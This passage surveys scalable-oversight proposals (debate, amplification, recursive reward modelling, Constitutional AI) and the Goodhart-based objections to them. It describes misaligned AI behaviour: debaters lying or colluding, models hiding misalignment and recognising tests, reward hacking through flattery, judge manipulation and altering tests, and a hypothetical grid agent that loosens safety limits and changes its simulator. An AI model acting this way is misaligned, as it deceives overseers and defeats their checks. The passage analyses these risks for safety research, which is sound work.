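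People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for noisy judgements. In their example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, excluding any with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and estimates that a person would see such a flaw in it with probability ¾. If Bob challenges her, human raters examine the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to ¾; otherwise Bob wins.

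Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long task. The guarantee therefore requires that if no judgement's probability shifts by more than δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K², so it stays fixed only if K does. Even with K fixed at 1, the constants in the published protocol require millions of ratings of the disputed step.

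Doubly-efficient debate covers less than the PSPACE result. It applies to work that a person with enough time could check in full, and it assumes the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Within those limits, a dishonest debater gains nothing from extra computing power, while a more capable honest debater can take on longer tasks with the same guarantee. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) extended the approach to a broader class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) then presented a protocol for the same class in which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

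### How good the judge has to be

The judge in the PSPACE theorem never makes a mistake, and the judge in the 2023 model makes only random ones, but human errors are often systematic. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no reply that the judge will accept.

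The case for debate is therefore a threshold claim. Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE result that a threshold exists, but not that people are above it. They suggest that if people are below it, judges could be trained or selected for ability, or researchers could find out which questions people can judge reliably. A majority vote of several judges is another option, but it has its own threshold. With five independent judges, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time if each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, but only 32 per cent if each is right 40 per cent of the time.

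Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier whose effect depends on the judge. A strong judge can use the arguments to correct biases and follow reasoning that nobody could produce unaided. With a weak judge, the best debater may be the one that exploits those biases most effectively, so below some threshold of judge ability, a more capable debater could make the outcome worse. They call this threshold model an intuition. The region between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

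A judge can also pick the wrong side because of a simple misunderstanding. In an informal debate between experts on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model in which the threshold is exact. In their "feature debate", the world is a list of features, and the question asks for a number f between 0 and 1 that depends on them. The debaters give answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing features, N each. They can't lie about a feature, but they can choose which ones to reveal. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them correctly on each feature and finishes with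 an estimate f̂. The first debater's payoff is

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second debater's is −u₁. The winner is therefore the debater whose answer is closer to what the judge ends up believing. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to the true answer.

If f depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If f depends on more than N features, the worst-case error is as large as possible.

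For example, suppose the question is whether 11 switches are all on. Each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each debater can reveal five features. All 11 switches are on. A debater arguing for the truth can show five of them, while the opponent reveals irrelevant features. Six switches remain hidden, so the judge puts the probability that all 11 are on at (½)⁶, or 1 in 64. The best answer for both debaters is 1/64, even though the truth is 1. They are already playing perfectly, so greater skill would make no difference. To get closer to the truth, the judge needs the patience to look at more evidence.

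Another hard case for the model is whether an odd number of switches are on, because the judge learns nothing until the last switch is visible. A debater can also stall by raising problems that sound serious and take the opponent a turn or more to explain away.

Debate works better when each piece of evidence bears on the question independently, as the pros and cons of buying a car roughly do. Each debater then presents the strongest evidence for one side, and any error comes from evidence they have no time to present. Kovařík and Carey also suggest checking whether swapping the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot. If it does, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well.

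### The 2018 image experiment

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset because the language models of 2018 weren't good enough to argue in words. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, which it did correctly 59.4 per cent of the time.

In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other committed in advance to a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, three each, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest player beat all nine possible lies, each in a separate game, on 88.9 per cent of the images. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

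When the liar did not have to commit to a digit and could win with any wrong one the judge chose, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. Most of the successful lies were that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules let players reveal only non-black pixels. Otherwise, an honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would be white.

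The experiment showed that evidence chosen by competing players can be much more informative than random evidence. It didn't test whether stronger debaters do better, since the players always used the same search method. It also didn't test training, because the players searched through possible moves with full access to the judge. Later researchers tested debate with language models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, compares debate with consultancy, where a single system argues to the judge without an opponent.

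### Conditions on the debaters and their training

Even with a good judge, debate as Irving and colleagues describe it needs three further conditions:

- **Evenly matched debaters.** Running both on the same network largely takes care of this, but the order of speaking can still favour one side. The debaters could make their statements at the same time, or debate each question twice with the order reversed.
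- **A strictly zero-sum game.** If both debaters earned a reward for appearing honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies. A debater that hacked the software so that both sides won would also remove the incentive to expose errors.
- **Training that gets close to equilibrium**, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees this. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose for a while to whichever of them starts lying again.

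Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to equilibrium would sometimes miss arguments but not deliberately mislead the judge. They admit this hope is "far from a solid argument".

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) found that the training condition can fail even when honesty is a winning strategy. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the debaters know how the judge will rule. In the paper's model, the debaters must infer this from one verdict at a time and never see the correct answers. For some problems, opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

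Wrong verdicts are also more harmful than wrong labels in ordinary online learning, where a good method's error rate eventually falls to the rate of wrong labels. For any d greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues found debate problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge makes k errors, the learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to d × k. With d = 20, ten wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of 200 mistakes. This lower bound applies to every learner, so greater capability can't overcome it.

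## Amplification: each trained model helps people supervise the next

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, copies of an AI model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of the new model to tackle harder questions. Each new model also gives the person better help with supervising the next.

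### The loop

Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. It takes about ten years to find out how a finished system performs, but a person can ask how useful each design would be, what it would cost and what could go wrong. These questions can be split further. To estimate construction costs, for example, one copy of the model can look for comparable projects and another can work out how this one differs from them.

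The person then weighs the answers, which involves value judgements, such as how much future harm matters compared with immediate harm. The model learns from the person's final answers, so it learns these judgements along with the facts. AlphaZero also improves by learning to match the results of a longer search, but the rules of its game determine who won. In amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how the person combines the individual answers.

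Let H stand for the person and X for the current model. Amplifyᴴ(X) is the team made up of H and several copies of X. A round of training works like this:

1. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion.
2. A copy of X answers it.
3. H asks further subquestions in the light of the answers so far, then writes a final answer, A.
4. X learns to answer Q with A.

At the start, X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy these simple answers. H can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers in turn. As with the judge in debate, a second model learns to imitate H and generates X's training data in H's place.

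All this assumes that a person working with several copies of X can do better than one copy. The advantage can be small, since X still has something to learn if ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one. Christiano and colleagues think that coordinating copies is easier in some ways than running a human team, because the copies can work one after another and have no office politics.

The assumption gets harder to satisfy as the model improves and the person has less to add. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a case where it seems to fail. CriticGPT, a model that finds faults in AI-written answers, did better than individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. That test didn't involve splitting questions among copies, but if the same result held in amplification, the team's answers would be no better than X's own, and X would stop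 improving.

### A growing tree of people

Suppose H can ask ten subquestions. After the first round, X imitates one person working alone. In the second round, H and ten copies of X do the work of 11 people, and X learns to imitate the whole group. If Nₙ is the number of people whose work X imitates after n rounds, then

Nₙ₊₁ = 1 + 10Nₙ

The number grows to 111, then 1,111, and passes a billion in the tenth round. Yet answering a question in any round takes only one person and ten subquestions.

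Christiano calls the ideal version of this tree HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Whenever he uses it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. In 2016, Christiano considered HCH his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, though he saw plenty of problems with it. For example, if Hugh is more guarded, the answers are more likely to reflect his interests, but the tree is less capable.

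A trained model only approximates this tree. Since it learns from final answers, it can drop the splitting and find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, because solving each part separately can be very inefficient. But people can then check every step in the tree without checking the steps the model takes.

Amplification and debate both break a question into smaller ones that a person can handle. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the answer comes from a debater with a position to defend. Christiano has said that he and Irving consider the two proposals nearly equivalent, in that probably both will work or neither will.

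### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five computing tasks. For each, they counted how often training required H's input on how to split a question or combine the answers.

| What the model had to find | Times it consulted H |
|---|---|
| Where an item ends up after repeating the same reshuffle of 64 items many times | 7,000 |
| The value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another | 6,000 |
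| The total of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Which of several separate trees a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |

In the reshuffling task, for example, H finds where an item ends up after 40 reshuffles by asking where it is after 20, then asking where an item in that position would be after 20 more. Each of these questions splits into two questions about 10 reshuffles, and so on down to a single reshuffle, which H can look up.

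Amplification solved all five tasks. It needed somewhat more training steps than ordinary training on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. But ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only thousands or tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. On the reshuffling task, the amplified system also stayed slightly more accurate than the model learning from it, as a supervisor should.

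But the experiments used a hand-written program in place of the human, H, that already contained a good way to split each kind of question. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. The experimental tasks also each had a single right answer and involved no value judgements. The results show that the loop can be stable without an outside score to guide it, but the experiments didn't test whether the process preserves a person's aims.

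### Why a better assistant makes a better supervisor

The argument for safety works like a proof by induction in mathematics. If the first model is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the person wants, and each aligned model leads to another aligned model, then every model in the series is aligned. Each round has to meet two conditions:

- If the copies of X are aligned, the team of H and the copies is aligned too.
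- If the team is aligned and sufficiently more capable than the model in training, the new model is aligned.

Capability helps with the second condition. A supervisor who falls behind the model, like the user of Christiano's party planner, can't tell whether it has done a good job. With amplification, the user could have copies of the previous planner check the budget, the guests' allergies and the contract with the venue. A better planner can be harder to supervise, but it is also better at helping the user supervise the next one.

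The supervisor therefore has to get better at checking just to keep up with the work, so the induction supports only the claim that safety is preserved as capability grows.

A better supervisor also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) assesses outer alignment (whether the training objective is a good one) separately from inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that objective). Amplification can supply better answers to learn from, but a model might match those answers in training and behave differently elsewhere. Even a small chance of this can add up over many rounds.

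### The corrigibility basin

The induction needs a property that can persist from one round to the next, and in *Corrigibility* (2017) Christiano proposes corrigibility. A corrigible system helps people find out whether they have built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. It also helps them make sure that later systems do the same. Exact agreement with human values would be a poor choice of property, because each model might pass on a slightly distorted version of those values.

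In Christiano's design, this disposition comes from trying to satisfy the overseer's short-term preferences, such as wanting the system to stop when someone presses the off button. The system stops because the overseer wants it to, and this reason doesn't weaken as the system learns more about the world, unlike the robot's reason to wait in the off-switch game.

This is also why Christiano thinks the system doesn't need an exact model of human values. Suppose it chooses actions by predicting how the overseer would answer the question "How happy would you be if I did this?" If a plan works only because it misleads the overseer, even a rough model of people is enough to predict that the overseer would object. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much more pessimistic alignment researcher, suggested that this prediction seems easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replied that recognising deception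 in a plan is objectively easier than inventing a deceptive plan. If so, a system clever enough to deceive its overseer should also be able to predict that the overseer would object.

Christiano concludes that a failure to predict the overseer becomes "less likely as your agent becomes smarter". If today's systems can predict people well enough to be corrigible, he expects their superintelligent successors to manage it too. But better prediction leads to better behaviour only if the system acts on the approval it predicts. Christiano limits the argument mostly to situations like those in training. For other situations, he suggests adversarial training, which looks for cases where a system fails.

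He also argues that corrigible systems tend to become more corrigible. For example, a travel assistant might overestimate how much its user cares about price. If it simply pursued its own goals, it would favor a successor with the same goals, so the mistake would persist. A corrigible assistant can predict that the user would prefer a more accurate successor, even if it hasn't identified its own mistake, so it would help the user find and correct the mistake.

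Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction" because systems that start with different small errors all move towards an acceptable outcome. The same reasoning applies to amplification. A team made up of a person and many copies of a model might gradually drift away from what the person alone would want, but it will keep trying to correct the drift as long as the drift isn't large enough to destroy corrigibility.

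The induction is an argument only that alignment survives each round, while the basin implies that small errors also shrink from one generation to the next. But that improvement comes from repeated correction, and a more capable system doesn't necessarily correct itself more. The claim about predicting the overseer is the only direct claim that greater capability makes a safety failure less likely.

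Christiano describes his reasoning as "not at all formal" and accepts that some small changes could still push a system out of the basin. He gives roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. In *Prize for probable problems*, he lists the possibility that amplification doesn't preserve corrigibility. Critics have questioned whether the basin exists.

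### Recursive reward modelling

Amplification can also train a model on ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a reward model to predict a user's feedback on what an AI agent does, then training the agent to earn high scores from the reward model. When a task is too hard for the user to judge alone, an agent from an earlier round helps.

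In one of their examples, the user wants to train an agent to write a fantasy novel. Assessing every draft unaided would take far too long, so the user first trains other agents to summarise the plot, check the spelling, follow how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel. With the agents' help, the user can judge many more drafts.

The method depends on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues note that this may not hold for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as giving it, but they expect it to hold if the agent must also explain its answer. The evaluation must also cover every important aspect of the work. If nobody checks the plot of a novel, for example, the agent could write one that is beautifully phrased but makes no sense. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list things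 to check and another look for what the list has missed.

Leike and colleagues think greater capability could improve or reduce safety. A stronger agent might find more surprising ways to do the wrong thing, but it might also be better at avoiding dangerous situations. They also suggest that an agent with experience of many real-world tasks may have learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, which would make it easier for people to explain what they want. Their main argument, though, is that alignment can be preserved from one agent to the next. If reward modelling produces aligned agents and errors accumulate only up to a limit, an induction like Christiano's would show that every agent in the series is aligned.

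### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic went further in replacing human judgement. They trained a model to be harmless using about ten written principles, which they called a constitution. People still judged how helpful the model's answers were, but nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless.

In the first stage, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers. For example, when a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful in its reply. It responded that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy, and it rewrote the reply as a refusal. The researchers trained a language model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, an AI model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and the researchers used its choices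 as the training signal for harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether larger models make better judges. They wrote 438 pairs of answers and decided which answer in each pair was more helpful, honest and harmless. Larger language models agreed with their choices more often, and the larger models did significantly better when they reasoned step by step first. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would be about as accurate as specialised models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements.

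This is direct evidence that one skill a supervisor needs improves with capability. But the researchers already knew which answers they considered better, so the test doesn't show that larger models can judge work that people can't. Crowdworkers did find the finished assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues say that an AI could supervise very powerful systems if it keeps pace with their capability and stays aligned with people's goals. Better judgement lets the supervisor keep pace but doesn't guarantee that it stays aligned.

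### Oversight that grows with the system

Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) includes the same idea, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call amplified oversight in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They aim to judge each output as well as a person could if they understood all of the system's reasons for it and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. Since oversight gets harder as the gap between people and AI grows, they want AI systems to help find those reasons, for instance through debate.

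The plan assumes that AI won't become much more capable in a single step. Developers can then test their methods on each new system and prepare for the next few levels of capability. Shah and colleagues also expect more capable AI to improve monitoring. A system that needs little compute could check everything and pass suspicious cases to a more capable one. In case training fails, they also propose treating the model like an untrusted insider and limiting what it can access. Amplified oversight reduces hard questions to simple ones, but they warn that people may be systematically biased even on the simple ones.

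*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that oversight improved with general capability in all four games it studied, which included debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. The systems being overseen improve too, so whether oversight succeeds also depends on which side improves faster.

Josh Clymer argues that the two sides can keep pace. His post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) replies to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. They worry that a system that behaves well on tasks people can check will behave very differently once it has far more power. Clymer answers that each generation only has to align a slightly more capable successor, so no single generation has to make the whole leap.

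For example, developers might train agents to do AI research that would take a human expert 12 months. They could then ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month projects. The weaker agents could combine their work to evaluate the stronger system. They could also test it by withholding the outcomes of past events, asking it to forecast them, and grading its answers.

Clymer argues that AI systems can do more checking as they do more work. If new agents write code ten times as fast, developers can also assign ten times as much AI labour to reviewing it. He describes a "basin of instruction following", in which agents that follow instructions in some situations build agents that follow them in more. Greater capability is supposed to bring greater safety here, but only if the first agents already follow instructions reliably on long research projects.

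Clymer admits that AI systems may already be misaligned by the time they can do such research. A commenter objected that he was assuming the problem was solved from the start. Clymer replied that an agent people can trust with a year of research should be much easier to build than one they can trust with unlimited power. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would be too dangerous to trust. If they are right, the process would never have a safe model to start from.

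## The opposing view: a stronger system does more damage with a wrong objective

Yudkowsky and Soares also support a broader objection to all three proposals. Each design leaves some error in the system's aim, whether in the assistant's beliefs, the judge's verdicts or the supervisor's answers. A more capable system exploits that error more thoroughly, so better inference, planning or argument can make the outcome worse.

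Yudkowsky calls the mechanism Goodhart's curse. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, optimising a measure U of some true value V "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". For example, IBM once paid programmers per line of code, which made the number of lines a worse measure of productivity. The curse also applies to machines that learn what people want. If a machine's estimate of how much people value a plan is accurate for most plans but too high for a few, a thorough search will tend to find those few.

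*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book by Yudkowsky and Soares that Clymer answered, makes the extreme version of this case. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, also presents AI as an extinction threat.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is more positive about current language models, calling most of them "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks developers can fix today's failures because people can still read what a model did and see what went wrong. But once a system is smarter than its overseers, its actions may be too complex for them to follow, leaving them without the ground truth they need to correct it. He also expects stronger models to hide misalignment better, and notes that models are already improving at recognising tests.

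Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, because these tasks reward gathering resources and power. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20 to 25 per cent, and he thinks developers have barely encountered the problem yet. His argument applies mainly to judging systems by their behaviour. He sees no similar reason why examining a model's internal workings should get harder as models improve, and he thinks scalable oversight (methods by which weaker supervisors judge stronger systems) could also help.

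### When an error becomes harmful

Even with a perfectly written objective, training would leave some error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives three familiar sources of this error: a model may be unable to represent the best behaviour, it learns from limited data, and training may stop short of the best version of the model. The paper concludes that no realistic training process produces a system that fully satisfies its specified objective.

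An error in the objective doesn't by itself make capability harmful, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple case in which the proxy equals the true value plus independent random noise. Suppose the true value and the noise are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a system picks the plan with the highest proxy score. If it considers 10 plans, the winner has an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. If it considers 1,000, those averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29. The stronger system overestimates its plan by about twice as much but still gives the person a better plan.

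Sceptics must therefore also assume either that high scores eventually require sacrificing something people value but the proxy omits, or that the search reaches situations where the proxy no longer reflects what people want.

### What an incomplete objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an objective that leaves out some of what a human values. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the human is better off with more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot maximizes, as far as it can, a proxy that counts only J of the L attributes.

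Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could give up a little more of it to gain something the proxy includes.

For example, suppose three units of a resource can be split among a, b and c, and the true value to a person is √a + √b + √c. The proxy counts only √a + √b. The robot starts from a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 2, and moves resources from c to a and b in equal amounts.

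| Units moved out of c | a, b, c | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.25, 1.25, 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

A weak optimiser that can move only one unit gives the person the best possible result. A stronger one moves further, and after about 1.78 units the person is worse off than at the start. The proxy rises the whole way, so it doesn't show when the person's result starts to get worse.

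In this example the damage is limited because c can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers unlimited damage. For any utility level u, however low, fully optimising any incomplete proxy will leave the human at or below u, provided a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly speaking, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad.

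Diminishing returns can produce this condition. It is enough that:

- the value gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and shrinks towards zero
- value and resource use are both sums of separate contributions from each attribute
- the resource cost of a further unit of any attribute never falls below some positive amount.

The theorem applies to attributes that the proxy ignores entirely. Giving an attribute too little weight can do much less harm. If the robot in the example counted c at half its real weight, it would maximise √a + √b + 0.5√c and stop at a = b = 1.33 and c = 0.33, however powerful it was. The true value there would be 2.89, which is still higher than at the start.

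### How much designers would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information designers would need to put into a fixed objective to make it safe. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brings them about. Under their assumptions,

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p measures how reachable outcomes are. Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. D is larger when the safety threshold is further above the result of optimising an arbitrary objective.

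Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale that runs up to 1, an arbitrary objective leads to about 0.01, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the designers need at least 2.3 million bits. If they ask people which of two outcomes is better, each answer provides at most one bit, so they need at least 2.3 million answers. That would be expensive but possible, but Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far larger. They suggest that for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

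One example given for this view is an agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted.

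Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent under the right limits can use even a poor proxy to do better than an uninformed agent, a result they call Goldilocks' law. The main weakness of their bound is that, in its basic version, it assumes the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes with identical values, but one group's value still reveals nothing about another's. People's preferences have far more pattern than that, and a system that could learn the pattern might need much less information.

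### Stronger agents with flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the sceptics' prediction in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and scored each agent on the true reward. They varied the agents' capability in four ways.

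| What they increased | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the neural network | All four environments | True reward fell with five of the nine proxies |
| Training time | Riverraid | True reward rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of the agent's actions | Traffic | Proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward fell |
| Quality of the agent's information | COVID-19 | Proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward fell slightly |

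In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then moved faster, which raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped cars waiting.

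For four of the nine proxies, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so tests on smaller networks gave little warning. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were still strongly correlated. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad behaviour by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent, but every detector they tried did poorly on at least one task.

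Two of the five failures are less clear-cut. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counts as a failure only because the researchers defined the true reward as the expected cost to a less wealthy patient. In the COVID-19 task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Their true reward fell because the researchers also counted the political damage from acting before the public could see the danger.

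With the other four proxies, larger networks caused no such fall. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and for shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. A more capable agent can therefore earn more of the true reward even when it is trained on an imperfect proxy.

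### Optimising a learned reward too far

Gao and colleagues studied the same problem in language models optimised for high scores from a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of people, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices and used them as proxies.

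They optimised language models against these proxies by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which produces n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true score first rose and then fell:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true score, and d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before optimisation. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α reflects how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Under best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Halving β therefore doubles both the maximum gain and the distance the model can move before the true score starts to fall.

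Longer optimisation eventually did harm, as sceptics would expect. But larger reward models had a smaller β, so a more capable evaluator could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, once the reward model had been trained on about 2,000 comparisons.

The researchers also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same in both models. In this experiment, the harm came from more optimisation, not from a larger model. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, though, and warned that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They wrote that these regularities might break down if later models could.

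Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how far human feedback can support optimisation. They derived a rule for the best gain in true score:

gain ∝ √min(K, log M), roughly

Here K is the KL divergence that the developers allow and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K exceeds about log M, stronger optimisation adds no useful gain and risks making the answers worse. More data helps only slowly. If log M is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

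In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, the reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true scores. The predicted curve fitted the peak scores closely for every size of reward model, although a curve based on log M itself fitted nearly as well for the smallest one. Because all the answers came from a single language model, the results concern the strength of optimisation and don't show whether larger language models exploit a proxy more.

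A 2026 survey makes a stronger claim about capability. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write that reward hacking, meaning high scores without doing the intended task, gets worse as models get smarter. They explain this by compression. A reward squeezes many human concerns into one number, so a valid proof and a convincing fabrication may get the same score. They describe four kinds of exploit that become more active as models gain ability:

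1. padding answers or flattering the user
2. inventing reasoning to support a guess
3. manipulating the judge
4. changing the tests or tools that produce the score.

Marklund and colleagues likewise point to reports of coding agents that altered tests to raise their scores. These reports make deliberate manipulation, which Gao and colleagues considered beyond the models of 2022, a practical concern. But a ranking of exploits doesn't measure how often stronger and weaker models cheat on the same task. A more capable model knows more ways to cheat but can also complete more tasks honestly, so it could cheat more or less often overall. Whether training also teaches systems a general aim of pleasing their grader is a separate question.

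### Designs without a fixed proxy

Supporters of the three proposals can accept most of this evidence but deny that it applies to the proposals, because it mainly concerns fixed objectives. The assistant in Russell's design keeps revising its beliefs about what people want. In debate, a false claim that fools the judge at first may fail later, once an opponent has learned to refute it. In amplification, the supervisor improves with every round. Marklund and colleagues' bound assumes that designers specify the objective once, in advance, and they name continual learning of preferences as a possible solution.

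Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy can help. In the three-unit example, an extra unit is at first worth more in a or b than in c, so the human tells the robot to increase a and b. When all three reach 1, an extra unit is worth the same in each, so the human stops the robot there, which is the best possible point.

The guarantee holds only if the robot wastes no resources, lets the human change the proxy, and acts slowly compared with the human's reactions. A fast enough robot could reduce c to 0 between two checks. If the robot might waste resources, the human's safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

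Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning gives a similar result. If developers divide the optimisation into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh feedback for each, the gain becomes d(α − β log d + β log k), provided α and β stay the same. The true score then peaks at k times the original value of d. The researchers expect this to hold only up to some maximum k.

Uncertainty can protect people even before the machine learns anything more. Suppose the assistant in the three-unit example knows that a and b matter, and believes that c matters just as much with probability q and is worthless otherwise. It then maximises √a + √b + q√c. If c does matter, the person ends up better off than at the start whenever q is above 0.4, no matter how well the assistant optimises.

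To answer this, a sceptic has to show that some part of the design stays wrong as evidence arrives, and so acts as a fixed proxy. The assistant's prior could do this. In the tomato salad example, if q starts at 0, the assistant strips c completely.

A wrong model of the human could have nearly the same effect. Suppose q starts at 1 per cent, and the person objects each time the assistant takes something from c. If the assistant believes that such objections are nine times as likely when c matters, two objections raise q to 45 per cent, which is enough to prevent a net loss. If it believes that people object just as often whether or not c matters, q stays at 1 per cent and the assistant takes almost everything.

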